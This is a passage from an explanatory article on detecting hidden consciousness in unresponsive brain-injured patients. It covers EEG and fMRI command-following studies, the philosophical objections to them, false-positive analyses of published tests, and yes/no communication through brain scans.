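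The researchers trained the program separately on each patient's recording, because injured brains differ and a pattern learned from healthy volunteers might not fit. The disadvantage is that any consistent difference counts, even if it doesn't resemble the normal response to a movement command. A slight muscle twitch or a difference in how the two sentences sound could in principle be enough. Claassen warns in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Hidden Consciousness Detectable with EEG Just Days after Brain Injury* that a poorly designed test can mistake such artefacts for brain activation.

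Healthy people also fail these tests. Fló and colleagues asked 38 volunteers to imagine opening and closing a hand, flexing a foot, or both, for 15 seconds at a time. Their program detected the imagined movements in only 15 of the volunteers. All 38 were awake and could follow instructions, so the absence of a signal is weak evidence that a person didn't understand or didn't try.

### Patients in the first days after injury

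Claassen's team tested 104 patients in a New York intensive care unit who did not respond to spoken commands. Some could follow an object with their eyes or reach for a painful spot. EEG showed a brain response to the commands in 16 patients (15 percent), at a median of four days after injury.

| Outcome | EEG response | No EEG response |
|---|---|---|
| Followed commands before leaving hospital | 8 of 16 (50%) | 23 of 88 (26%) |
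| Could function independently for eight hours a day after one year | 7 of 16 (44%) | 12 of 84 (14%) |

The odds of reaching that level of independence were 4.6 times as high for patients with an EEG response as for those without one. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 17.1, so the true advantage could be slight or very large. However, 12 of the 19 patients who reached that level had shown no EEG response.

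In a commentary on the study, the neurologist Peter Forgacs points out that individual patients' results varied a great deal between sessions. Among the four positive patients with more than three recordings, one responded in only one of eight sessions, another in two of eight, and the other two in one of five and two of five. Sedation, natural fluctuation or chance could explain this. Forgacs calculates that up to five of the 104 patients might be false positives, because the researchers set their false discovery rate at 5 percent. But a false discovery rate normally limits the share of *positive* results that are wrong, so the expected number would be about one of the 16 positive patients.

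Six of the patients with an EEG response died. Four of them died after a decision to withdraw life-sustaining treatment, so nobody knows how far those four might have recovered.

The better outcomes suggest that the EEG signal reflects a real feature of the patients' brains, but they do not show that the patients were conscious when they heard the commands. The signal might instead indicate that the pathways needed for later recovery had survived. Forgacs notes that the study offers no direct evidence that patients understood the words, and McDonough reports that other studies have found no link between such responses and recovery.

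Near-infrared spectroscopy, another bedside method, measures blood oxygen by shining light through the skull. In *Near-Infrared Spectroscopy to Assess Covert Volitional Brain Activity in Intensive Care*, it detected responses to movement commands in 18 of 19 healthy volunteers and 8 of 23 clinically unresponsive patients. Patients with a detected response were more likely than the others to follow commands within a week, but the difference could have been due to chance.

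### The six-centre study

Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) studied a much larger group in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*. They combined data that six specialist centres had collected between 2006 and 2023 on 353 adults, half of whom had traumatic injuries. The typical patient was 38 years old and had been injured about eight months earlier. Examiners who did not know the brain results assessed each patient with the CRS-R within a week of the brain test. Depending on the centre, patients had to imagine playing tennis, imagine or attempt a hand movement, or pick out particular sights or sounds. Everyone had fMRI or EEG, and about a third had both. A response on either method counted as positive.

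| Bedside diagnosis | Patients | Positive on fMRI or EEG |
|---|---|---|
| Coma or vegetative state | 140 | 28 (20%) |
| MCS minus | 101 | 32 (32%) |
| **No command following at the bedside** | **241** | **60 (25%)** |
| MCS plus | 77 | 26 (34%) |
| Emerged from MCS | 35 | 17 (49%) |
| **Command following or speech at the bedside** | **112** | **43 (38%)** |

The 60 positive patients in the upper half of the table have cognitive motor dissociation (CMD). Of these, 32 were in MCS minus, so they had already shown signs of awareness at the bedside, and the brain test added evidence that they understood language. The other 28 had seemed unconscious at the bedside, and they made up 20 percent of the patients in a coma or vegetative state. People often describe this result as showing that a quarter of unresponsive patients are aware, and McDonough says much the same, but that figure includes the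 32 patients who had already shown signs of awareness.

Even that 20 percent cannot be generalized to all vegetative patients. Some centres enrolled every eligible patient in intensive care, while at others relatives volunteered patients who had survived for months or years and could travel to a research hospital. The centres also used different tasks and analyses. The share of patients with CMD ranged from 2 percent at one centre to 45 percent at another, and the study cannot show how much of this gap comes from differences in patients rather than methods.

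CMD was much more common after traumatic injury (39 of 108 patients) than after cardiac arrest or another cause of oxygen loss (4 of 45). Patients with CMD also tended to be younger, with a median age of about 31 compared with 45 for the others. Bodien and colleagues examined each factor separately, so they cannot tell whether youth itself matters or whether younger patients just have more traumatic injuries.

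The lower half of the table shows that fMRI and EEG detected no response in 69 of the 112 patients who followed commands or spoke intelligibly at the bedside. The brain tests are harder than squeezing a hand, because a patient has to remember the task and keep doing it for minutes. The centres also set strict statistical thresholds to avoid false positives, which makes weak responses easier to miss.

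Patients were more likely to test positive when they had both fMRI and EEG. Among those who did not follow commands at the bedside, 18 percent of patients who had only fMRI were positive, compared with 13 percent of those who had only EEG and 46 percent of those who had both. False positives can explain only a small part of the increase, since two tests with a 5 percent false-positive rate each would together produce a false positive in nearly 10 percent of patients who cannot follow commands. The patients who had both tests may also have been more able to begin with.

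The fMRI and EEG results agreed barely more often than expected by chance, which is harder to explain. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when two tests agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. For example, if 30 percent of patients pass each of two unrelated tests, the results will still match in 58 percent of cases, and kappa will be 0. Kappa for fMRI and EEG was between 0.02 and 0.04, so knowing that a patient had passed one test was almost no help in predicting whether they would pass the other.

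Bodien and colleagues suggest that patients' awareness may have fluctuated between the tests, or that fMRI and EEG measure different abilities. False positives would also lower the agreement between the tests. The positive results are unlikely to all be false, because the share of positive patients rises from 20 percent in the lowest diagnostic group to 49 percent in the highest, so the tests evidently detect something related to ability. But if one method gives a positive result and the other doesn't, the positive result is weaker evidence about that patient than the overall figures suggest.

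### From a response to awareness

The argument that the woman was conscious rests on two features of her 2006 scans: her brain responded differently to the two instructions, and each response lasted until the next cue. To produce this pattern, she apparently had to understand the sentences, remember which task she was doing and keep at it for half a minute without prompting. A person who does that is acting intentionally. Since people who act intentionally on a new request are normally conscious, she probably was too.

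Doctors rely on a similar argument when a patient squeezes a hand on request, but they can see the hand close. With a scanner, researchers must infer both the understanding and the act from a change in blood flow.

This is a form of *reverse inference*, concluding that a mental process occurred because a brain region associated with it was active. The inference is stronger when that region is rarely active without the process. The supplementary motor area is a poor indicator on its own, because many tasks activate it. The 2006 experiment also had evidence from timing and from a second task that produced a different pattern, and an alternative explanation has to account for all of it.

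### Whether words alone could trigger the activity

The neurologists Parashkev Nachev and Masud Husain (2007) suggested in *Comment on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* that the word "tennis" alone might have activated the patient's brain areas for that action. Many experiments have shown that merely seeing or hearing something connected with an action can do this, sometimes without awareness. Comparing the response with rest could not rule this out, because "imagine playing tennis" mentions a sport and "relax" does not. Nachev and Husain proposed comparing it with "do not imagine playing tennis", which contains the same key words but gives the opposite instruction.

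They also denied that the patient had shown a decision to cooperate, because the experiment could not distinguish refusal from inability. If her brain had not responded, the researchers would have concluded that she was unaware, without considering that she might have refused.

Owen and colleagues replied that automatic responses to words last a few seconds and occur mainly in areas that process words. The patient's brain activity lasted the full 30 seconds, in areas that people use for imagining movement and finding their way. The researchers also scanned a healthy volunteer who heard sentences such as "The man played tennis" without being told to imagine anything. Using the same analysis, they found no sustained activity in any of the four regions.

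The reply makes it unlikely that the activity was a simple reflex to words. But it relies on one volunteer, and a healthy brain may not be the right comparison. A damaged brain might be unable to end a response that would normally fade within seconds. Owen and colleagues also dismissed the demand to show that the activity *cannot* occur without the mental act, since this would take an infinite number of experiments. They are right, but researchers can still measure how often it occurs without the act, which requires more than one control subject.

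The pair of commands in Claassen's EEG study comes closer to what Nachev and Husain wanted. Both commands mention opening and closing the hand, so that mention cannot explain why the brain responded differently to them. But they still differ in sound and in the meaning of one verb, and a brain that registered "stop" without awareness might produce a difference the program could detect.

### Brain activity and mental acts

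Nachev and the philosopher Peter Hacker developed a more general objection in *Covert cognition in the persistent vegetative state* (2010). They argue that brain activity is not itself an act and does not imply one. Healthy people show a certain pattern of brain activity when they imagine tennis, but it does not follow that everyone with that pattern is imagining tennis. The supplementary motor area is also active when people hold back from a movement or watch somebody else move.

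Their best example comes from patients with damage to one parietal lobe. Some can see an object on their weaker side when it appears alone, but miss it when another object appears on the other side at the same time. Scans show strong activity in their visual areas even for the object they do not notice. If such patients could not speak, someone who reasoned as Owen's team did would conclude that they had seen both objects.

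Nachev and Hacker reject the comparison between inferring from the woman's scans that she imagined tennis and inferring from wet grass that it rained. They argue that people know from experience what usually makes grass wet, but nobody has comparable experience of how brain activity relates to mental life in vegetative patients. Healthy volunteers cannot supply it, because the question is whether the patients are like them. Nachev and Hacker add that if a patient hears "move your hand" and shows normal brain activity but no movement, the activity clearly does not prove that the hand moved. In their view, using an imagined movement only makes the same failure impossible to see.

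Nachev and Hacker also describe a hypothetical patient who would produce exactly the scans that Owen's team recorded. This patient can only repeat whatever activity the last instruction set off, until another arrives. They would no more call such a patient conscious than a keyboard with sticky keys. The 30-second response, Owen's main evidence against a reflex, could therefore be a symptom of brain damage.

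These arguments show that the scans do not prove consciousness and that "beyond any doubt" was too strong, but they are less convincing as reasons to give the scans little weight. Inferences about other people's minds are never proofs, and they usually rest on a resemblance to people who can report. The patients who fail to notice an object had activity in areas that process vision, which is weak evidence about activity that depends on carrying out an instruction. The hand example leaves out the difference between moving and trying to move. A completely paralysed person who hears "move your hand" may well try, and the test is meant to detect the attempt.

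The objection applies to visible movements as well as brain scans. Nachev and Hacker say that a patient who blinks on command has not shown understanding unless he responds differently to "do not blink". By that standard, many patients whom doctors now diagnose with MCS plus would lose the diagnosis. The CRS-R's repeated trials only partly meet this standard, but most clinicians would say that a patient who repeatedly squeezes a hand when asked has understood the request.

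Communication would persuade Nachev and Hacker. A patient who used brain activity as a code to spell out sentences would show as much understanding as a locked-in patient who dictates a book by blinking. A few correct yes-no answers would show only the abilities needed to give them. Martin Monti and colleagues took a step in this direction in 2010, when a patient answered questions by imagining tennis or a walk.

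### Intention without initiative

In *Consciousness, Intention, and Command-Following in the Vegetative State* (2017), the philosopher Colin Klein accepts that the patients who respond are probably conscious, but he rejects the usual reason for thinking so. He compares them to people with severe *akinetic mutism*, a rare condition in which a person can hardly form or maintain an intention to act. People with this condition may lie still and silent although they are not paralysed, and can look very much as if they are in a vegetative state. *Unconsciousness or unresponsiveness in akinetic mutism* (Comanducci et al., 2023) describes a patient with extensive damage to the inner surfaces of both frontal lobes, whose long unresponsiveness and disorganised EEG fitted a diagnosis of vegetative state.

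In *Consciousness in the persistent vegetative state*, a blog post about joint work with Will Davies, the philosopher Neil Levy compares the patients in the imaging studies to people with akinetic mutism. People with akinetic mutism start almost nothing by themselves, but with the right prompting they can follow instructions and answer questions, in some cases even about a text they have just read. The patients in the imaging studies have damage in many of the same brain areas. They too may act only because the experimenter's instruction gives them an intention that they could not form themselves.

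If Klein is right, following commands does not show that patients act intentionally, but other evidence could still support the conclusion that they are conscious. People with milder akinetic mutism describe a strangely empty state of mind, and some who recover from the condition remember what went on around them. Levy doubts that this is enough, because the descriptions may themselves be prompted responses, and a person might later recall information that was not conscious when the brain stored it. Only some patients report such memories, and their reports may not apply to people who give no outward sign of consciousness.

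Levy's doubts about memory would also apply to most other reports of past experience, including those of patients who describe having been awake during surgery. These doubts lower confidence in Klein's conclusion but give no particular reason to think that the patients felt nothing. Klein's comparison is also uncertain, since damage in similar places does not guarantee the same disorder. But it suggests that a patient who never acts spontaneously may still respond to a clear and repeated prompt, so a lack of spontaneous behaviour is poor evidence that the patient is unconscious.

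### Evidence of cognition and evidence of experience

A reliable positive result is fairly direct evidence of cognition. Even Nachev and Hacker's hypothetical patient would need to process language well enough to start the right activity. The review *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* distinguishes such results from brain responses to speech that involve no task. Those responses show that the brain processes language, but not that the patient has done anything with it.

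A positive result is weak evidence of the upper limit of a patient's intelligence. The neurologist Brian Edlow, who worked on the six-centre study, tells McDonough that people who can do these tasks may have quite a high level of consciousness, though he expects a broad range. Nachev and Hacker would credit a patient only with the abilities the test has shown. Their rule is sensible for intelligence, because imagining tennis on request does not show that a patient can follow an argument, remember last week or make a decision about treatment.

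The conclusion that the patient has experiences also depends on the premise that a human brain does not respond to commands in this way without consciousness. In earlier work, Levy accepted that the 2006 experiment might show access consciousness but doubted that it showed phenomenal consciousness. Levy also thinks that well-practised routines generally do not require consciousness, but imagining a tour of one's house when asked to in a scanner, and stopping when told to rest, is hardly a well-practised routine.

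## How often the command tests are wrong

In 2011, Damian Cruse and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that 3 of 16 patients in a vegetative state had followed commands during an EEG. EEG equipment is cheap and portable, so the result suggested that many hospitals could test patients this way at the bedside. Two years later, a second team reanalysed the same recordings and found no convincing evidence that any of the 16 had done the task. The teams reached different conclusions because they disagreed about how many independent observations the recordings contained.

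### The dispute over the 2011 study

Cruse's team began each block of trials by asking the patient to imagine moving either the right hand or the toes whenever a tone sounded. Fifteen tones followed, a few seconds apart, with no repeat of the instruction. Patients completed between four and eight pairs of blocks. For every tone, the researchers measured the EEG's power in four frequency bands at 25 electrodes and 300 moments, which produced 30,000 numbers. A support vector machine, the type of program that Claassen's team later used, learned to separate "hand" trials from "toe" trials and then classified the trials in a pair of blocks left out of its training.

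Cruse and colleagues used the binomial distribution to decide how many correctly sorted trials were too many to be luck. This is valid only if the trials are independent, like repeated coin flips. They shared their data and software with Goldfine, Bardin and colleagues, who showed in *Reanalysis of "Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state"* (2013) that the patients' trials were not independent. Trials from one block resembled each other much more than they resembled trials from another block of the same task. The likely causes are muscle tension and arousal, which drift over minutes. If a patient's jaw is tense in one block and relaxed in the next, a program that picks up the tension may get all 15 trials of a block right, or all 15 wrong, without detecting any imagined movement.

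The web appendix to the reanalysis compares this to counting one coin flip as ten. In 100 flips of a fair coin, more than 60 heads come up less than 2 percent of the time. If someone flips the coin only 10 times and records each result ten times, more than 60 of the 100 entries will be heads about 17 percent of the time. Extreme results become more common in both directions. Goldfine and colleagues found that the program also sorted the patients' trials *worse* than chance too often, which a real difference between imagining a hand and imagining toes could hardly explain.

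A second problem was that Cruse's team had always tested the program on a hand block and a toe block that were close together in time. When Goldfine and colleagues tested it on blocks further apart, accuracy fell to chance in one of the three positive patients and below chance in another. The program had apparently learned something about neighbouring stretches of the recording.

In their reanalysis, Goldfine and colleagues replaced the coin-flip formula with a permutation test. They shuffled the "hand" and "toe" labels of whole blocks and checked how often the program did better with the false labels than with the true ones. Two healthy volunteers remained clearly positive. Among the patients, only patient 13 passed (p = 0.0286), and that result was no longer significant after a correction for having tested 16 people.

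Patient 13's case is less settled than this suggests. Four pairs of blocks can be relabeled in only 35 different ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 35, or 0.0286, which this patient achieved. The simplest correction for testing 16 patients requires a p-value of about 0.003, which was impossible with so little data. Other evidence does count against the patient having followed the commands. None of the 16 patients showed the weakening of EEG rhythms that normally accompanies an imagined movement. The program could also sort patient 13's trials using the half-second before the tone, which the original paper had reported as non-significant because of a typographical error. But it could do the same for one healthy volunteer, perhaps because people were still imagining the previous movement. Goldfine and colleagues claimed only that the method gave no convincing evidence of a response,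 and avoided calling the patients negative.

Cruse, Chennu and colleagues (2013) published a reply in the same issue of *The Lancet* as the reanalysis. Two months earlier, in *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, Cruse, Chennu and colleagues (2012) had reported EEG evidence from a revised method that a man repeatedly diagnosed as vegetative over 12 years was trying to move his hands on command. He alternated the attempts with periods of rest, and the researchers judged significance with permutation tests. Testing later patients with a better method does not restore the evidence about the three from 2011, and little evidence remains for patients 1 and 12 in particular.

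### Running the tests when nobody gives a command

The dispute concerned one method and 16 people. To find out how often such tests are wrong in general, researchers need recordings in which they know nobody was following a command. In 2025, the Curing Coma Campaign Collaborators proposed a "ghost response check", in which a laboratory runs its usual analysis on recordings made without any task, so any positive result is false.

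Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) ran this check on ten published EEG analyses for command following in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms*. They rebuilt each analysis from its publication or public code. They then took ordinary clinical EEGs from 974 patients, most of whom were awake or asleep during a routine or epilepsy recording, and marked commands on them at the times each study had used, although no one had spoken any. After finalizing every rule, they repeated the test on 730 new patients. A third group consisted of 544 people in a coma about 24 hours after cardiac arrest.

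Seven of the ten analyses flagged between 0 and 6.9 percent of the first group as positive, and between 0 and 5.2 percent of the second. The other three did much worse:

- The analysis labelled "Goldfine 2011" compares the strength of EEG rhythms after a command with their strength in another period.
- "du Bois 2026" searches many settings of a classifier for the one that best separates two tasks. Its authors used it to decide which patients should start training with feedback from their own brain signals, which is a lower bar than a diagnosis.
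- "Guger 2018" asks patients to count vibrations at one place on the body and looks for the brain response that counted vibrations produce.

| Analysis | Error rate that the rule states or implies | Clinical EEG, first group | Clinical EEG, new patients | Coma after cardiac arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfine 2011 | 5% | 23.3% | 22.9% | 11.5% |
| du Bois 2026 | About 6% | 22.2% | 24.8% | 27.3% |
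| Guger 2018 | About 12% | 13.8% | 12.5% | 14.0% |

The last column is the most worrying, because doctors and families decide about life support in the days after a cardiac arrest. The du Bois rule flagged 29 of 83 patients whose EEG was almost flat.

All three analyses can detect genuine responses. The Guger rule flagged 36 of 38 sessions in which volunteers were counting touches on a fingertip. Among 51 volunteers who had imagined movements, the Goldfine rule flagged all 51 and the du Bois rule flagged 41. Both rules would therefore have passed the check researchers usually run on a new test, which is to try it on healthy people. But that check reveals little about how often a test detects a response when there is none. When Gorenshtein and colleagues shuffled the labels on the same volunteers' data, so that there was no response to find, the Goldfine rule still flagged 14 of the 51 and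 the du Bois rule flagged 15.

### Where the false positives came from

The Guger rule has a lenient threshold. The program tries ten times to identify the attended vibration, with a one-in-eight chance of being right by luck each time. The rule requires more than 23 percent correct, so three correct answers are enough. Luck alone produces at least three about 12 percent of the time, close to the rate in the table.

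The published rule also lets a patient pass on either of two runs, which raised the share of false positives to 24.5 percent. Studies using this kind of test have given patients up to seven runs. Among 639 patients with enough recording for seven runs, the share with at least one positive run rose from 14.1 percent after the first to 62.9 percent after the seventh.

Even with better tests, repeated sessions raise the chance of a false positive. One patient in Claassen's study responded in one of eight sessions. At a 5 percent false-positive rate per session, that patient had a 34 percent chance of at least one positive result by luck alone.

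The du Bois rule picks the best result from many settings and time points, and compares the peak of a long task period with the peak of a short baseline. The longer period offers more chances for a high peak, so its peak tends to be higher even in random noise, and the rule flagged 38.4 percent of 500 noise recordings. Du Bois and colleagues also reported a label-shuffling test. When Gorenshtein and colleagues required patients to pass it too, the share of false positives fell to about 2 percent in both clinical groups and 1 percent after cardiac arrest. The high figures therefore apply to the entry rule for training, not to all the evidence that du Bois and colleagues offered.

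The 2011 Goldfine analysis has a fault much like the one in Cruse's study. Gorenshtein and colleagues included this analysis among the ten methods they tested, but not the 2013 reanalysis of Cruse's data by Goldfine's group. The 2011 test estimates the strength of each rhythm several times from the EEG that follows a single command, weighting the signal differently each time. To judge how reliable the average is, it uses a procedure called the jackknife, which leaves out one estimate at a time and measures how far the average moves. But estimates from the same command are closely related, so leaving one out changes the average very little, and the result looks more certain than it is.

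The correction leaves out a whole command at a time. On clinical EEG, this gave a variance about 3.9 times what independent estimates would give, so the margin of error roughly doubled. Gorenshtein and colleagues finalized the corrected version before running it on new patients. It flagged 6 of 722 (0.8 percent), compared with 22.9 percent for the published version. Among patients tested after cardiac arrest, it flagged 12 of 494 (2.4 percent).

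The correction reduced detection only slightly. In 61 sessions in which stroke patients alternated between imagining hand movements and resting, the corrected test flagged 93.4 percent and the published one 98.4 percent. These patients could cooperate, so the figures don't estimate sensitivity in unresponsive patients. Imagined movement is also easy to distinguish from rest. When 47 patients with a recent stroke imagined moving the left or the right hand, the corrected test could tell the two apart in only 4.3 percent of them. A difference between task and rest may just mean that the person became more alert or made some effort when the task began. It is good evidence that the person engaged with the task, but weaker evidence that they imagined the particular movement. Nachev and Husain criticised the 2006 experiment's comparison of task with rest.

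### What the results mean for earlier studies

Claassen's method was among the seven with low rates. Gorenshtein and colleagues ran the original public code, which flagged 6.9 percent of the first group and 3.4 percent of the second. If the same rates held among the 104 patients in Claassen's study, about four to seven would test positive by chance. That is close to the five that Forgacs allowed for. It is well above the one expected if the study's 5 percent limit is read as a false discovery rate. Even with seven false positives, more than half of the 16 positive patients would still have responded to the commands.

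Cruse's disputed 2011 rule also produced fewer false positives than one might expect. It flagged about 2 percent of new patients, which is low, though four times the rate its formula implies. At 2 percent, the chance of three or more false positives among 16 patients is less than 1 in 100. This does not vindicate the original result, because the 2011 patients had muscle noise that changed from block to block, and most people who come in for a routine EEG are much less severely injured. It suggests that the same faulty assumption can cause many false positives in one group of patients and few in another, so a laboratory cannot assume that a rate measured in other patients applies to its own.

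Gorenshtein and colleagues rebuilt the methods from their publications and could not reproduce all of them exactly. They had no access to the commercial software behind some of the tests, they replaced manual cleaning of the EEG with automatic rules, and the original researchers did not review their versions. Where a publication left a choice open, they used the option that produced the fewest positives, which favours the published methods. Even so, two versions of the du Bois rule, written independently from the same text, flagged 26.5 percent and 96.0 percent of the same recordings.

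Most of that gap came from whether trials from the same block could appear in both the training data and the test data, which the publication does not state. If they can, the program can learn to recognise the block instead of the task. Keeping each block's trials together cut the second version's rate from 96.0 to 42.5 percent. Cruse's study had the same problem with related trials fifteen years earlier.

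The study also measures something narrower than a clinical false-positive rate, because its patients heard no commands. A patient who hears "move your hand" might react automatically to the voice, and that reaction could produce a false positive that would not appear in silent recordings. Many of the clinical EEG patients were conscious, so their positive results were wrong about command following but not necessarily about consciousness. The study covered only EEG, so it gives no false-positive rate for fMRI.

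### What a positive or negative result is worth

The difference between a 5 percent and a 23 percent false-positive rate matters because most unresponsive patients probably cannot follow commands, and any of them could produce a false positive. Suppose that 15 percent of 1,000 patients can follow commands mentally and that the test detects 38 percent of those. In the six-centre study, 38 percent of the patients who followed commands or spoke at the bedside tested positive.

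| Out of 1,000 patients | 5% false-positive rate | 23% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, can follow commands | 57 | 57 |
| Positive, cannot | 43 | 196 |
| **Share of positive patients who can** | **57%** | **23%** |
| Negative, can follow commands | 93 | 93 |
| Negative, cannot | 807 | 654 |
| **Share of negative patients who can** | **10%** | **12%** |

With the better test, a positive result raises the probability that a patient can follow commands from 15 to 57 percent. With the worse one, the probability rises only to 23 percent, which should hardly change anyone's mind. A negative result is weak evidence with either test. Even with the better test, which has a 5 percent false positive rate, it lowers the probability only from 15 to about 10 percent, so a family told that the test "found nothing" has learned very little about what the patient can do.

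The reliability of a result depends as much on how common the ability to follow commands is among similar patients as on the test's accuracy. If only 5 percent of patients with a certain kind of injury can follow commands, a positive result from the better test is right less than a third of the time.

The same reasoning applies to estimates of how many patients have cognitive motor dissociation. The share of positive results in a study mixes patients whom the test detected with patients whom it flagged by mistake. To recover the true share, one subtracts the false-positive rate from the observed share, and divides by the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. In the six-centre study, 25 percent of the patients who did not follow commands at the bedside tested positive. With a sensitivity of 38 percent, the two false-positive rates give very different answers:

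- At 5 percent, the true share is (25 − 5) / (38 − 5), or about 61 percent.
- At 23 percent, it is (25 − 23) / (38 − 23), or about 13 percent.

The true share of patients who can follow commands could therefore be more than half, or about one in eight, rather than the familiar "one in four". About 55 of the 60 positive results would be correct on the first assumption, and about 12 on the second.

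The lower answer is hard to accept for the study as a whole. One of the six centres found only 2 percent of its patients positive, far too few for a test with a 23 percent false-positive rate. A 2015 meta-analysis of 37 studies, cited by Mass General, found that 14 percent of patients diagnosed as vegetative responded to commands on fMRI or EEG, which is also below 23 percent. False-positive rates that high cannot have been the norm, although individual laboratories may have had them.

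The higher estimate is also uncertain, because it assumes that the test works as well in patients who show nothing at the bedside as in patients who can squeeze a hand. If its sensitivity in the first group were 30 percent instead of 38, the estimate would rise from 61 to 80 percent. An estimate that depends so heavily on a guess about sensitivity should not be quoted as a finding. Gorenshtein, Leibovitch and Young note in *Detection of Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* that published rates vary widely between studies, methods and settings. Differences in both kinds of error probably explain some of that variation.

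### Why the tests miss people who could respond

Gorenshtein and colleagues also ran one of the stricter analyses on recordings of 47 awake patients with a recent stroke whom researchers had asked to imagine moving a hand. It flagged only 9. Nobody could check whether the other 38 had complied, but so many are unlikely to have ignored the request.

Some misses happen because the patient is drowsy or sedated during the test. *Auditory Evoked Potentials Across Cognitive States*, a 2026 review, lists medication and passing states of low arousal among the reasons a single recording may show nothing, along with electrical noise and hearing loss. Because awareness varies so much in patients with long-standing injuries, *Do Patients Thought to Lack Consciousness Retain the Capacity for Internal as Well as External Awareness?* examined each patient about seven times in one week. The command test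 was also run in the same scanning session as the main experiment, since the patient's state might have been different on another day.

Movement also causes errors, because researchers discard the trials it spoils, and with less data a real response is harder to distinguish from luck. A reviewer of Goldfine and colleagues' reanalysis pointed to an example in the 2011 study. The program sorted 61.4 percent of patient 1's trials correctly and 61.9 percent of patient 2's. Patient 1 had 202 usable trials and counted as positive, while patient 2 had 113 and counted as negative. The reviewer argued that patient 2's result should have been "inconclusive". A laboratory that reports only "positive" or "negative" does not distinguish a patient who showed no response from one who gave too little data.

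The tasks are demanding. In Cruse's study, patients had to remember one instruction through 15 tones, then switch to the other limb, and keep this up for at least eight blocks. A patient with poor short-term memory might understand the first instruction but forget it by the fifth tone. Fatigue, boredom or a wish to be left alone would affect the recording in the same way.

Aphasia causes a different kind of miss. *Disorders of Consciousness, Language and Communication Following Severe Brain Injury* lists imagined movement and silent naming as the fMRI tasks used to show command following, and both require the patient to understand instructions. If a patient with aphasia fails, the test has correctly shown that they cannot follow a spoken command, but not that they are unconscious. A drowsy patient may well pass on another day, but repeating the test won't help a patient with aphasia. Adding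 bedside commands won't help either, because the patient fails those for the same reason.

### Balancing the two kinds of error

A laboratory that tests patients repeatedly can limit the extra false positives by fixing the number of sessions beforehand and setting a stricter threshold for each. To keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5 percent over five sessions, the laboratory needs to hold the risk in each session to about 1 percent.

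How much this reduces detection depends on the method. With thresholds set for five sessions, Gorenshtein and colleagues found that a single session of the Goldfine 2011 test still detected 95.1 percent of the stroke sessions that compared imagery with rest. The t-test from the du Bois analysis, which had to distinguish two kinds of imagery, detected only 16.4 percent. The Guger test detected 30.3 percent of runs in which people counted touches, and even that figure is somewhat inflated because the test's false-positive rate was above the target.

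Giving the commands in random order instead of in blocks addresses the cause of the false positives, because slow changes in muscle tension or arousal can no longer coincide with one of the tasks. In the clinical EEGs, random ordering kept the false positive rate between 3.6 and 6.0 percent for all ten analyses. However, it made some analyses much worse at detecting simulated responses, and nobody has tested whether patients could cope with switching tasks so often.

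The Curing Coma Campaign Collaborators called for systematic validation of these tests and minimum standards for reporting their results. Gorenshtein and colleagues add that anyone who reports a positive EEG result should state two figures. The first is how often exactly the same rule, including the number of runs that may count, flags people in recordings without commands. The second is how often the rule detects people known to be responding, at that same false-positive rate. A hospital can calculate the first figure without new patients, using EEGs it has already recorded for other reasons. Measuring how often patients test positive when they hear the commands but do not follow them is much harder, because no one has an independent way to identify those patients.

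## Answering questions through brain signals

The command "imagine playing tennis" names the activity that researchers then look for in the brain, so critics of the 2006 experiment could suggest that the word itself set off the response. The question "Is your father's name Alexander?" does not name the activity to imagine. When a patient has agreed to imagine tennis for "yes" and a tour of the house for "no", the right brain activity will appear only if the patient understands the question, remembers the name, recalls which image stands for which answer and produces that image. Researchers can also check the answer against the facts.

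A single correct yes-or-no answer is weak evidence, because a guess is right half the time. The probability of guessing n answers correctly in a row is (1/2)^n.

| Correct answers in a row | Probability by guessing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% |
| 6 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 20 | About 1 in a million |

A patient who makes mistakes has to answer more questions before guessing becomes an unlikely explanation. Guessing gets at least five out of six yes-or-no questions right about 11 percent of the time, but at least 15 out of 20 only about 2 percent of the time. These figures assume that the guesses are independent and that "yes" is the right answer as often as "no". If "yes" is right for five of six questions, a brain that produces the "yes" pattern every time will score five out of six without understanding any of them.

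### Yes and no in the scanner

In *Willful modulation of brain activity in disorders of consciousness* (2010), Martin Monti and colleagues used fMRI to try to get answers from patients who could not communicate. They first asked 54 patients in Cambridge and Liège, all in a vegetative or minimally conscious state, to imagine playing tennis or moving through a familiar place. Five could change their brain activity on instruction, including four diagnosed as vegetative. When examiners retested the five at the bedside, they found some sign of awareness in three and none in two.

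One of the five, a man injured in a traffic accident five years earlier, then answered questions about his life. He imagined tennis for one answer and a familiar place for the other, and each question took about five minutes of scanning. The cue to respond was always the word "answer", which mentioned neither tennis nor places. His brain activity matched the correct answer to five of the six questions. On the sixth, he gave no answer rather than a wrong one, because the relevant areas showed almost no activity.

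The chance of guessing all five answers correctly is 1 in 32, which alone would be modest evidence. Luck is even less likely than that, because random brain activity would rarely resemble either of the two patterns, let alone the correct one five times. The method also worked for all 48 questions put to 16 healthy volunteers. Bedside attempts to communicate with the man failed, although a later examination found inconsistent signs of awareness.

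Lorina Naci and Adrian Owen used attention instead of imagery in *Making every word count for nonresponsive patients* (2013). Patients answered by concentrating on the word "yes" or "no" while a recording repeated it, which changes the brain's response to that word. Two patients communicated this way. One was in a minimally conscious state, and the other had been in a vegetative state for 12 years and kept that diagnosis after the scans.

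Researchers can use questions with known answers to prepare for questions that only the patient can answer. In 2012 Owen asked Scott Routley, a Canadian whom doctors considered vegetative, whether he was in pain, and the scan indicated that he was not. Nobody can check that answer directly, so how much to trust it depends on how reliably he has answered checkable questions and on whether he understood "pain" as well as he understood a family name. If he did, his answer comes close to the verbal reports that researchers usually treat as evidence of experience.

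Yes-no answers do not fully meet Colin Klein's objection that patients might act only on intentions the experimenter supplies. Some people with akinetic mutism also answer questions, and Monti's patient never had the chance to raise a subject himself.

### Testing reasoning

Remembering a father's name takes memory and language but very little reasoning. Adam Hampshire and colleagues designed an fMRI test of logical thought in *Assessing residual reasoning ability in overtly non-communicative patients using fMRI* (2012). They used grammatical reasoning problems, in which the solver has to work out how two things are arranged from a sentence such as "The circle does not come after the square."

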